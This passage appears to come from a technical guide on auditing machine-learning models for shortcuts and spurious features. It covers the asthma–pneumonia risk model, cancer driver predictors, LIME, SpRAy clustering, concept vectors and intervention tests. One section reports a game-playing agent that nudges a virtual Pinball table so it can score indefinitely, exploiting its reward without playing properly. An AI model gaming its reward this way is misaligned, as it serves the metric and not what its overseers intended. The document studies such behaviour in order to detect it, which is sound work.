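An auditor can rarely decide from a feature's name alone whether a model may rely on it. The auditor has to find out who recorded each value and when, and what happened between then and the outcome used as the label. A project on pneumonia shows how important the last point can be.

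### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a group of institutions tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so random guessing would score 0.5.

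A less accurate program, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. This treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than those without asthma. In slides for another talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

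Suppose, using invented figures, that 11% of all patients die. Patients with asthma receive intensive care and 5% of them die, but 20% would die at home. The data include only their outcomes under intensive care, so an accurate model predicts a 5% risk for them. The held-out patients received the same care, so the validation score supports the prediction. If the hospital now sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the patients with asthma lose the treatment that made their risk low, and 20% of them die.

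The model estimates the risk of death for patients with asthma who receive the usual care, but the admission decision requires their risk of death if they are not admitted. More records from the same hospitals would not provide this second risk, because few patients with asthma went without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

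The researchers rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct it by changing a single weight. They knew how to fix the asthma problem in the networks too, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

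Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a model that is both readable and accurate. It computes

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where each fⱼ is a curve for one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a heatmap for a selected pair of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model gave up little or no accuracy.

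Doctors can inspect every term of this model as a graph. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the original project had not noticed either effect. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients in these two groups also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not yet confirmed it.

Other graphs reflected how hospital staff had recorded the data. For 91% of patients the heart rate was recorded as 0, the code for a value that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal. A 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory test related to kidney function, lowered the predicted risk, apparently because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look healthy. The model was therefore relying partly on doctors' impressions of their patients.

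Attributions could also have revealed the asthma pattern in a neural network, by showing negative contributions for patients with asthma, but someone would still have had to know that a negative sign was wrong for this use. The list should therefore state the direction in which each feature may influence the prediction, as in these possible entries for a model that advises on admission.

| Feature | Entry | Reason |
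|---|---|---|
| Age | Admissible; should not lower the risk in old age | Caruana and colleagues found a drop above age 100, probably an artefact of having few such patients |
| Asthma, chronic lung disease, chest pain | Doubtful; must not lower the risk | Treatment may have hidden the danger |
| Blood urea nitrogen coded 0 | Doubtful | The code reflects a doctor's decision not to test |
| Admitted through the emergency room | Forbidden | It presupposes the admission on which the model is supposed to advise |

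The entries would be different for an insurer. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under usual care, which are the deaths the data record.

### Cancer variants and the genes that contain them

Whether a model may use a gene's identity as evidence about a mutation also depends on the question the model is meant to answer. Among a tumour's many genetic variants, drivers help the tumour grow, while passengers are by-products of its rapid cell division. In the usual datasets, the known drivers lie in a small number of "driver genes" and the passengers are spread over thousands of genes. A model can therefore score well by recognising the gene, without learning what the variant does.

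Raimondi, Passemiers and colleagues (2021), in *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, tested how well the gene alone predicts whether a variant is a driver. Their dummy rule labels a variant a driver if its gene contains at least one known driver in the dataset. The rule reached an AUC of 0.981, while the best of 11 published tools reached 0.943. This comparison favours the rule, since it takes its list of genes from the test labels. Three of the tools did better than the rule on the area under the precision-recall curve.

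A second test set contained only the 153 genes in which both drivers and passengers occur. On this set, the dummy rule's AUC fell to 0.5, and the previously best tool's fell from 0.943 to 0.723. Five tools that predict whether variants are harmful in general, and were not designed for cancer, also dropped by 0.07 to 0.12, so some of the decline may come from harder examples. When the researchers also gave drivers and passengers equal weight within each gene, the best cancer tool had an AUC of only 0.645.

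Unlike a watermark, a gene has a real connection to the label, because mutations in some genes are more likely to drive cancer. Raimondi and colleagues distinguish whether a gene is likely to be a driver gene from whether a given variant in a driver gene drives cancer. Knowledge about the gene is legitimate evidence for the first question, but a laboratory that needs to answer the second should not accept a tool that mainly recognises genes.

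### The Pinball agent

People can also disagree about the purpose itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network that played the Atari game Pinball better than humans. Its relevance maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. Recordings of the games showed that the network moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a switch and scored indefinitely. These nudges never triggered the game's tilt mechanism, but a physical machine would tilt after a few strong movements.

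Training rewarded the network for points, and nudging earns points in the game on which the researchers tested it, so by that standard the strategy has no flaw. Lapuschkin and colleagues call it a rational choice from the perspective of scoring, but also count it among behaviours that people would consider cheating. They note that it might stop working if an update prevented excessive nudging. Whether to allow nudging depends on the goal. It can be admissible if the aim is a high score in this version of the software, but has to be forbidden if the aim is an agent that can play pinball. There is less room for disagreement about the source tag in the horse pictures, because nobody wanted a model that detects the tag.

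An unexpected strategy can be a good one. As a network trained on the game Breakout, its relevance maps shifted towards the corners of the playing field, where it had learned to dig tunnels through the wall. Human players use this strategy too.

### Competing criteria for a spurious feature

Researchers call a correlation "spurious" for several different reasons. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and classified the reasons they gave, often more than one per paper. In 126 papers (44%), the reason was that the correlation does not generalise to new data. In 104 (36%), it was that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28%) that it is harmful, and in 53 (18%) that a human would not use the feature. Only 12 papers (4%) used the usual statistical definition, that a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

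An auditor can turn these objections into three tests of a feature: whether it has a causal link to the label, whether its correlation with the label is stable across sites, and whether relying on it suits the model's intended use.

A causal test of a feature is whether changing it would change the true label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviewers who like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive review. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing the pizza with a movie leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses stability instead, and calls features spurious because they and their correlations with the labels tend to change when real-world data shift. Eisenstein explains that the two tests often agree because it is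 easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

Bell and Wang give an example of a correlation that is stable but not causal. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so brightness could help to predict tides, even though lighting up the coast would not move the sea. They also discuss filters for toxic comments. Minority groups are disproportionately the targets of online abuse, so words for these groups predict toxicity fairly reliably. A filter that relies on these words penalises harmless comments containing "gay" or "lesbian".

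The asthma rule passes the causal test in one sense, because asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths. It would also be stable across hospitals that treat asthma the same way, so the only reason to reject it is the model's intended use.

| Feature and use | Causal link to the label | Stable | Suits the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag, for recognising horses | No | No | No |
| Brightness of the night, for predicting tides | No | Yes | Yes |
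| Asthma, for an insurer's forecast | Yes, through treatment | While care stays the same | Yes |
| Asthma, for deciding on admission | Yes, through treatment | Until the model changes the care | No |
| Words for minority groups, for filtering comments | In some comments | Largely | No |

The intended use should therefore determine each feature's entry on the list. The other two tests still provide evidence of where a model is likely to fail, but they cannot distinguish the insurer's use from the hospital's.

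An auditor also can't compile the list by measuring correlations. Suppose that "was" and "wasn't" each occur equally often with "great" and "awful". None of these four words predicts a sentence's sentiment by itself, although swapping "was" with "wasn't", or "great" with "awful", reverses it. In ordinary text, however, almost every word correlates somewhat with the label. Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without domain knowledge.

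Some features should be allowed only in combination with other evidence. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to describe a feature's effect on the true label. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in an example with neither, adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so an auditor can forbid it. When the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. Even a perfect reader needs it, so the model may use it, but not as the only evidence. In the paper's experiments, removing such necessary features from a model's internal representation significantly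 reduced its performance.

### When removing a spurious feature does harm

Deleting a forbidden feature before training can reduce accuracy even if the feature contains no information beyond what the legitimate features provide, as Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*.

Their simplest example has two legitimate features, z₁ and z₂, a label y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and a spurious feature s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many weightings fit it perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as it tends to do in such models. Without s, the model predicts 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With s, it predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂, because weights of 1 and 1 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2. The correct weight for z₂ is 2,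 so the model with s is closer to correct if α is between 0 and 4, and exactly right if α = 2. If α = −1, removing s is better.

Similar effects appeared in real data. One neural network used a photograph and a separate entry for earrings to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. Removing the entry changed the network's accuracy.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with entry | Accuracy without entry |
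|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. In a linear example with two spurious features, removing one raised the weight of the other from 2/3 to 1.

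Khani and Liang supply the evidence for most of the good replies to the argument from accuracy. Removing the entry lowered average accuracy by one point, but the test images favoured the model that used it, because earrings still predicted lipstick in them. When the researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it stayed correct whatever the entry's value, that model's accuracy was 66.7%, against 82.5% for the model without the entry. Removing the entry also raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1%. The networks had only 1,000 labelled examples, and in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew. A retraining method that used unlabelled photographs recovered most of the lost average accuracy without using the entry.

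Removing a feature can also harm particular groups. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, replacing words such as "gay" with a neutral placeholder reduced a toxicity filter's overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments that had contained "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for the harmless ones but fell by 40 points for the toxic ones. The filter suppressed fewer harmless comments but let through more abuse of gay people. Part of the 40-point fall may be an artefact of the labels, because human raters had marked statements such as "username is gay" as toxic. However, some insults are toxic only because of the group they mention, and no filter can recognise them when that word is hidden. The auditor's list should therefore forbid a model from treating an identity term alone as evidence of toxicity, but allow it to use the term together with the rest of the comment.

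## Searching a whole dataset for suspicious decision rules

An auditor can't tell from a list of forbidden features which ones the model uses, and the list can't include a shortcut that nobody has thought of. The simplest way to find out what the model relies on is to read a few explanations of its predictions.

### What people learn from a few explanations

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME and tested whether explanations help people recognise a bad model. They deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

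The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the model's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the model in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again.

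| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. The selection of photographs also helped, since two in ten were exceptions to the snow rule. In the watermark example, only 2% of the images are exceptions, so a random sample of ten would contain no exceptions 82% of the time.

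*LIMEtree* (2020) questions whether LIME can measure the importance of snow in the husky photograph. If LIME hides a patch of snow by filling it with the patch's average colour, the patch turns off-white and still looks like snow, so the model's score may hardly change. This is a good reason to try other fill colours, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion about the deliberately bad model, because that model's answers on the 60 further photographs had already shown what rule it used.

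Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations with people who were not machine-learning experts. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first was trained on the original posts, including headers and author names, and the second on posts with many of these clues removed. The first classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly and the second 88.6%, but on a new collection of web pages about the same subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Participants recruited online compared explanations of the two classifiers on a handful of documents and were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. They did better when software chose the documents for variety than when it drew them at random.

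### How many relevance maps an auditor would have to read

If a cue occurs in a share p of a class, the probability of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen relevance maps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of the horse pictures have the source tag, so 14 maps have about a 96% chance of including at least one picture with the tag. Most real shortcuts could be rarer, and one odd map may not be enough to make an auditor suspicious.

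| Share of the class with the cue | Chance of at least one in 14 maps | Maps for a 95% chance of at least one | Maps for a 95% chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 | 30 |
| 5% | 51% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 13% | 299 | 628 |

These figures are for one class. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so finding cues that occur in 1% of a class would require viewing about 300,000 maps. At ten seconds per map, that would take more than 800 hours.

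Reading a few explanations can also lead to a wrong general conclusion, even when every explanation is correct. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) examines a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP attribution of 0.48. Only 3.1% of more strongly positive words had an attribution at least that high, so a rule generalized from that example would usually be wrong. To cover 90% of those words, the researchers had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which shows little more than that positive words seldom count against a positive verdict. The expectation that the model ignores words such as "for", meaning that it gives them attributions between −0.05 and 0.05, held for 64% of them.

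Software can reduce the reading by choosing which explanations to show. Submodular pick, a selection method from Ribeiro and colleagues, first computes an explanation for every input. It gives feature j the importance Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of that feature in explanation i. It then repeatedly picks the explanation that adds the most importance from features not yet covered, until it reaches the number the auditor is willing to read. This avoids showing ten explanations that all depend on the same word, but it gives rare cues lower priority. If all weights are 1, a word in 64 explanations has an importance of 8 and a word in one explanation has an importance of 1.

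The method also needs features that mean the same thing in every input. The word "great" is the same feature in two reviews, but the third patch of one photograph does not correspond to the third patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues left selecting images to future work.

### Spectral relevance analysis, step by step

Lapuschkin and colleagues' spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups the relevance maps for a class, so an auditor can cover the whole class by inspecting a few maps from each group. It groups maps rather than photographs because similar photographs may have different maps. If the model recognised one brown horse by the animal itself and another by a tag in the picture, the two relevance maps would differ even if the pictures looked alike.

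The software first computes a relevance map for every image of the class, always for that class's score. It then shrinks the maps to the same small size. Shrinking a map from 500 × 400 pixels to 20 × 20, for example, reduces it from 200,000 numbers to 400, which makes the comparison faster and less sensitive to small displacements.

The next step builds a similarity graph, in which each map is a point and similar maps have strong links. Delzer and Bender describe a common choice, which links each map only to its k nearest neighbours and gives the link between maps hᵢ and hⱼ the strength

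sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

The width σ determines which distances count as small. Suppose maps based on the same cue are 1 apart and maps based on different cues are 2 apart. With σ = 1, their similarities are 0.61 and 0.14, a clear difference. With σ = 10, they are 0.995 and 0.980, so all maps look alike. With σ = 0.2, both are practically zero.

From the table of similarities S, the software computes the graph Laplacian L = I − D⁻¹S. Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix that contains each map's total similarity dᵢ to the others. An eigenvector of L is a list u, with one number per map, for which Lu = λu, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. For a symmetric S, it satisfies

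λ = Σ sᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² / Σ dᵢuᵢ²,

where the upper sum runs over all pairs of maps. The eigenvalue is therefore small if strongly linked maps have nearly the same number in u. If the graph consists of several groups without any links between them, a list can be constant within each group at no cost, and there are as many zero eigenvalues as groups. Weak links between the groups turn all but one of these zeros into small positive values.

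Suppose three of five maps highlight a horse and two highlight a tag, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0.05 between the groups. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.18, 1.48, 1.48 and 1.87. The jump from 0.18 to 1.48, called the eigengap, comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two clusters. The first eigenvector has the same number for all five maps, and the second has one number for the horse maps and another, with the opposite sign, for the tag maps. An ordinary clustering method can separate the groups using each map's entries in these two eigenvectors as its coordinates.

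In the last step, the auditor looks at images and maps from each cluster, works out what they have in common and compares it with the list of permitted features. A plot that places similar maps close together can help. The algorithm does not identify which clusters represent flaws, and it treats a cluster of riders the same way as a cluster of tags.

Looking for images with unusual internal representations may not be enough to find suspicious decision rules. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) put a small grey square on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a dataset with ten classes. In a second version, they put the square on 10% of all pictures and labelled those as aeroplanes, as an attacker might. They then ranked the pictures labelled as aeroplanes by how far their internal representations deviated from the average. The ranking identified the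 pictures with a square perfectly in the second version (AUC 1.0), but hardly better than chance in the first, because a genuine aeroplane with a square still has all the usual features of an aeroplane. Both networks were weak, with under 50% accuracy on clean pictures, and the square may have influenced the first network less than the second.

### Horse tags, aeroplane borders and laptop lids

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. For the Fisher vector classifier, whose reliance on the source tag single maps had already suggested, it found four strategies for "horse". One cluster contained maps that highlighted a horse and rider, and another contained maps that highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The remaining two both contained maps of the source tag, one for upright pictures and one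 for wide ones. (The researchers also confirmed the role of the tag by cutting and pasting it.)

An auditor might have left the hurdles off the list, for example. They often appear with horses, but a model that relies on them would have trouble recognizing a horse in a field.

The tag probably forms two clusters because SpRAy compares maps position by position, and resizing the images puts the tag in different places. If two maps have all their relevance on different pixels, the distance between them doesn't depend on what those pixels show, so a tag in one corner is as far from a tag in another corner as from a horse's head. Clustering relevance maps can therefore split a single rule across several clusters, and a cue that moves around may not form a cluster at all.

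More surprisingly, the search also found a flaw in the neural network that had looked sound in the comparison on horses. Its maps for "aeroplane" produced large eigengaps, and in one cluster the relevance was at the edges of the image. The network accepts only square inputs, so the developers had padded the borders of the photographs. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly uniform blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers had previously inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. More maps might not have helped them, since blue padding near the edge of an aeroplane picture is easy to mistake for sky.

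An auditor can read 20 lists of eigenvalues but not 1,000, so Anders and colleagues gave each class a separability score. The score increases with the distance between clusters and decreases with the spread within them, averaged over several ways of clustering. Auditors inspect the classes with the highest scores first. For a network trained on ImageNet, "laptop" had a strikingly high score because of a large cluster of nearly identical computer-generated images of laptop lids on a white background. The garbage truck class had a cluster of images with a watermark, and the mountain bike class had one with a grey border and a watermark. In the class "stole" (the garment), one cluster showed mannequins, with high relevance on their heads.

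The researchers then checked by hand the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, the score predicted well which classes contained a suspected shortcut. In the other two samples it barely predicted this, and some of the lowest-scoring classes contained one. The researchers judged what counted as a suspected shortcut by looking at the images, so these results do not establish how strongly the network relied on each one.

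Their experiment with handwritten digits directly measured how much networks relied on colour. For each digit, they coloured 20% of its images, trained a separate network, and then tested it with every validation image coloured. For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the separability score was high, and accuracy fell from 98–99% to below 30%. The network for 8 also tended to mistake coloured digits for an 8, but its score was close to zero, so the search would have missed this shortcut. The network for 1 had a high score but made comparatively few such mistakes.

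### Searching by concept instead of position

Position matters less in the deeper layers of an image network. Each of these layers has many channels, which are sets of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. If one channel responds to printed letters, its total relevance can be similar wherever the letters are. Delzer and Bender therefore recommend considering SpRAy on the attributions of deeper layers. These attributions can also separate cues that overlap in the image, such as a background's texture and colour, which a relevance map would show in the same place.

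The layer where clusters separate most clearly varies by class. In the ImageNet network, Anders and colleagues found the highest separability at the input for laptops but in an intermediate layer for swimming trunks. An auditor who searches only one layer could miss a cluster that is distinct in another.

A cluster of channel attributions is hard to interpret because a channel is not a place in the image. Concept relevance propagation makes such a cluster visible by running the backward pass of layer-wise relevance propagation through only the channels that the auditor selects. The map shows which pixels contributed to the prediction through those channels. An ordinary map of a face might highlight the mouth and a watermark together, while separate maps for two channels could show each on its own. The auditor can go through the channels in turn to look for concepts that contribute to many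 predictions.

Concept activation vectors start from examples that the auditor supplies. One set of images contains the concept, say a clinic's tag, and the other doesn't. The software records the activations a of one layer for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weights form a vector v that points from "no tag" towards "tag". The model's sensitivity to the concept is then

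S = ∇ₐf · v,

the rate at which the score changes when the activations move in that direction.

A variant that is less sensitive to noise uses v = cov(a, q)/var(q), where q is 1 for images with the tag and 0 for the others. Because q has only two values, v is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Suppose a layer has one channel for the lesion and one for the tag, and the later layers compute lesion + 3 × tag. If the two sets differ only in the tag, v is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is 3. A sound model that uses only the lesion would have a sensitivity of 0.

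Now suppose the tagged photographs also show larger lesions, with average activations of (3, 1) compared with (1, 0). The vector becomes (2, 1), and the sound model gets a sensitivity of 2, which is a false alarm. Delzer and Bender advise taking both sets from the same class so that the features of the class do not influence the vector. Even that might not be enough here, because malignant lesions also vary in size.

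Since the auditor has to supply the examples, a concept vector can measure a suspected shortcut but cannot discover an unknown one. It is useful after SpRAy, whose clusters provide the two sets of examples. Automatic concept discovery is meant to find shortcuts the auditor does not already suspect. It takes pieces of many inputs, groups similar ones and reports the groups that matter to the model's predictions.

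### An automated search in sound recordings

A relevance map of a recording is a curve over time, and an auditor has to listen to the recording piece by piece. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a search that needs only the classifier's outputs and produces a short list of words.

The software divides a recording into segments of 100 milliseconds, silences different combinations of them and measures how the classifier's output changes. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, learns to predict the output from the combination of silenced segments, and its feature importances show which segments mattered. The software keeps the most important segments, roughly 10% of the recording, and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining sound in words. For each of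 these models, a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts that recur in the class and are absent from other classes. The final list keeps the concepts found with at least three of the six audio-language models.

For the test, the researchers selected recordings in which a target sound always came with a second sound, and trained a classifier on each selection. They counted the second sound as a learned shortcut if the classifier did significantly better on test recordings that contained it than on those without it. They measured performance as the average of the recall for the target sound and the recall for all other sounds.

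| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Shortcut learned | Concept on the final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Yes | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Yes | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Yes | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | No | None related to clocks |

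The search clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, it gave only "continuous sound", which would still help an auditor know what to listen for. One of the captioning models identified the wind, but its answer was dropped because three models had to agree.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms. The evidence for this is weaker than for the detections, because the recordings for the five comparison classifiers did not contain the second sounds, so "laughter" or "wind" had little chance of appearing on their lists. Only the dog classifier had the second sound in its recordings without having learned to rely on it. The lists also included concepts that an auditor would have to follow up. The list for the applause comparison classifier included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". Crowd noise was common in the recordings and could be a real shortcut, but "explosion"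 misdescribed dense applause, and the beep was probably music that the silencing had cut short.

In these tests, every recording of the target sound also contained the second sound. If a cue appeared in only 1% of a class, a sample of 30 recordings would have about a 26% chance of including it at all, and a single occurrence would not meet the requirement that a concept recur.

### Models trained without labels

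Many developers now start from a foundation model, which someone else trained on a very large dataset, often without labels for any particular task. The model turns an image into a representation, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar images. The developers then train a small classifier on these numbers. An auditor can ask why the foundation model represents two images as similar even before that classifier exists, when there is no class score to explain.

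Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to pairs of images. The similarity of images x and x′ is the sum over k of Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′), where Φₖ is the k-th number in an image's representation. BiLRP divides each Φₖ among the patches of its image, then multiplies the shares for every pair of patches, one from each image. For example, if the representation is a single number, one X-ray might have a value of 4, with 3 from printed text and 1 from the lungs, and another a value of 3, with 2 from text and 1 from the lungs. Their similarity is 4 × 3 = 12. The text in the two images contributes 3 × 2 = 6, the lungs contribute 1 × 1 = 1, and combinations of text and lungs contribute the remaining 5.

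The researchers examined PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on its representations of X-rays from two sources. All images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were negative, while a collection on GitHub had both positive and negative images. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, with both classes weighted equally. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it classified 40% of the negative ones as COVID-19. There were only 25 negative GitHub images, so the exact 95% confidence interval for that percentage runs from about 21% to 61%.

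BiLRP attributed the similarity between pairs of positive X-rays to text-like marks on both images. The researchers did not need the classifier or the source of each image to find this. A classifier for another disease that used the same representation could also rely on the text, and an audit of the COVID-19 classifier would not reveal that.

General-purpose models had similar problems. CLIP, which learned by matching images with their captions, rated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. A classifier for eight kinds of truck, trained on CLIP's representations, fell from 85.0% to 80.5% accuracy when the researchers inserted a logo into every image. Accuracy barely changed for classifiers based on SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that had learned by matching altered versions of the same photograph. However, in photographs of fish, these two models responded to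 the people holding the fish. On a balanced set of fish photographs that all included people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. A network trained with labels fell less, from 86.2% to 84.2%.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the way the models learn. Text in an image helps a model match the image with its caption, and a person in the centre of a photograph helps it match two crops of that photograph, because the person is likely to appear in both. Both shortcuts would still help in training if the collection of images were larger.

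The problem also affects anomaly detectors, which learn from images of faultless products and flag whatever differs from them. One simple detector compared each new image with its nearest neighbours among the faultless ones. Its relevance maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but also much of the background. Breaking the relevance down by spatial frequency showed that the background's share came from very fine detail. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths out this detail, the detector missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%.

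### Whether a search can find what nobody suspects

In the experiments with coloured digits and sound recordings, the researchers knew which cue they had planted. The clusters may be easy to recognise only for someone who already knows what to look for. The searcher has to choose the layer, the size of the maps, the number of neighbours, the width σ and the number of clusters, and can adjust them all until the known cue appears. An auditor of a real model does not know the cue in advance, so cannot choose the settings this way.

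Recent experience supports much of this objection. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a shortcut. It produced two distinct clusters for the zeros in a set of handwritten digits, half of which were colored red. But even though they knew the shortcut in every dataset, they report that the method struggles with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. They also stress that interpreting the clusters requires domain knowledge.

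Imbalance is a problem because of how the similarity graph is built. In a class of 300 images, a cue that appears in 1% of them produces only three relevance maps. If the graph links each map to its four nearest neighbours, as in the digit experiment of Anders and colleagues, each of the three has at most two neighbours with the same cue, so at least two of its links go to maps without it. Unless σ makes those links very weak, the three maps merge into a larger cluster. Linking each map to only two neighbours could keep the three separate, but it would tend to break larger groups into fragments, leaving the auditor many meaningless clusters to inspect.

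Searches of this kind can still find unsuspected shortcuts, at least when the cue is frequent and stays in one place. The aeroplane padding is the best evidence, since nobody had planted it, inspection by eye had missed it, and the eigengaps led researchers to it. The horse tags are weaker evidence because the researchers already knew about them. The laptop lids and mannequins were found by ranking the classes, which required no prior suspicion about any of them, although people still had to recognise what the clusters had in common. If a cue is rare or variable, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is sound.

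An auditor who can retrain the model can estimate how weak a shortcut the search can detect by copying the digit experiment. The auditor adds an artificial mark to 1% of one class, retrains the model and checks that it relies on the mark. A colleague who doesn't know about the mark then runs the search. If the colleague misses it, the search would probably also miss a natural shortcut of that size. If the colleague finds it, that is evidence that the search can detect marks of that kind, but weaker evidence that it can detect cues such as a colour cast or background texture.

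## Confirming a suspicion with altered inputs and outside data

Suppose a search finds a cluster of relevance maps that highlight a source tag. The auditor can then hypothesize that the model classifies these pictures as horses because of the tag. More maps can't settle the question, because every attribution depends on assumptions about references and absent features. An intervention test is more direct. The auditor adds, removes or alters the tag, leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, and measures how the predictions change. Pfungst tested Hans this way by staying bent until the fourteenth tap.

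### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, define a score for tests that add a suspected shortcut. The auditor collects inputs that lack the shortcut and that the model does not assign to the suspected class, adds the shortcut to each, and counts how many switch to that class. For a shortcut c and a class j, the spurious score is

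SC(c, j) = P[ŷ(x + c) = j | x lacks c and ŷ(x) ≠ j],

where ŷ(x) is the class the model predicts for input x, and x + c is the same input with the shortcut added. The condition excludes pictures that the model already classifies as j, since they cannot switch to it.

For example, suppose an auditor has 400 pictures that lack the tag and that the model does not classify as "horse". With the tag added, the model classifies 352 of them as horses, so the spurious score is 352/400 = 0.88, with a 95% interval from about 0.84 to 0.91. Because any object pasted into a picture might confuse the model, the auditor repeats the test with a neutral patch of the same size in the same place, and 40 pictures (0.10) switch to "horse". Subtracting this share from the spurious score leaves 0.78.

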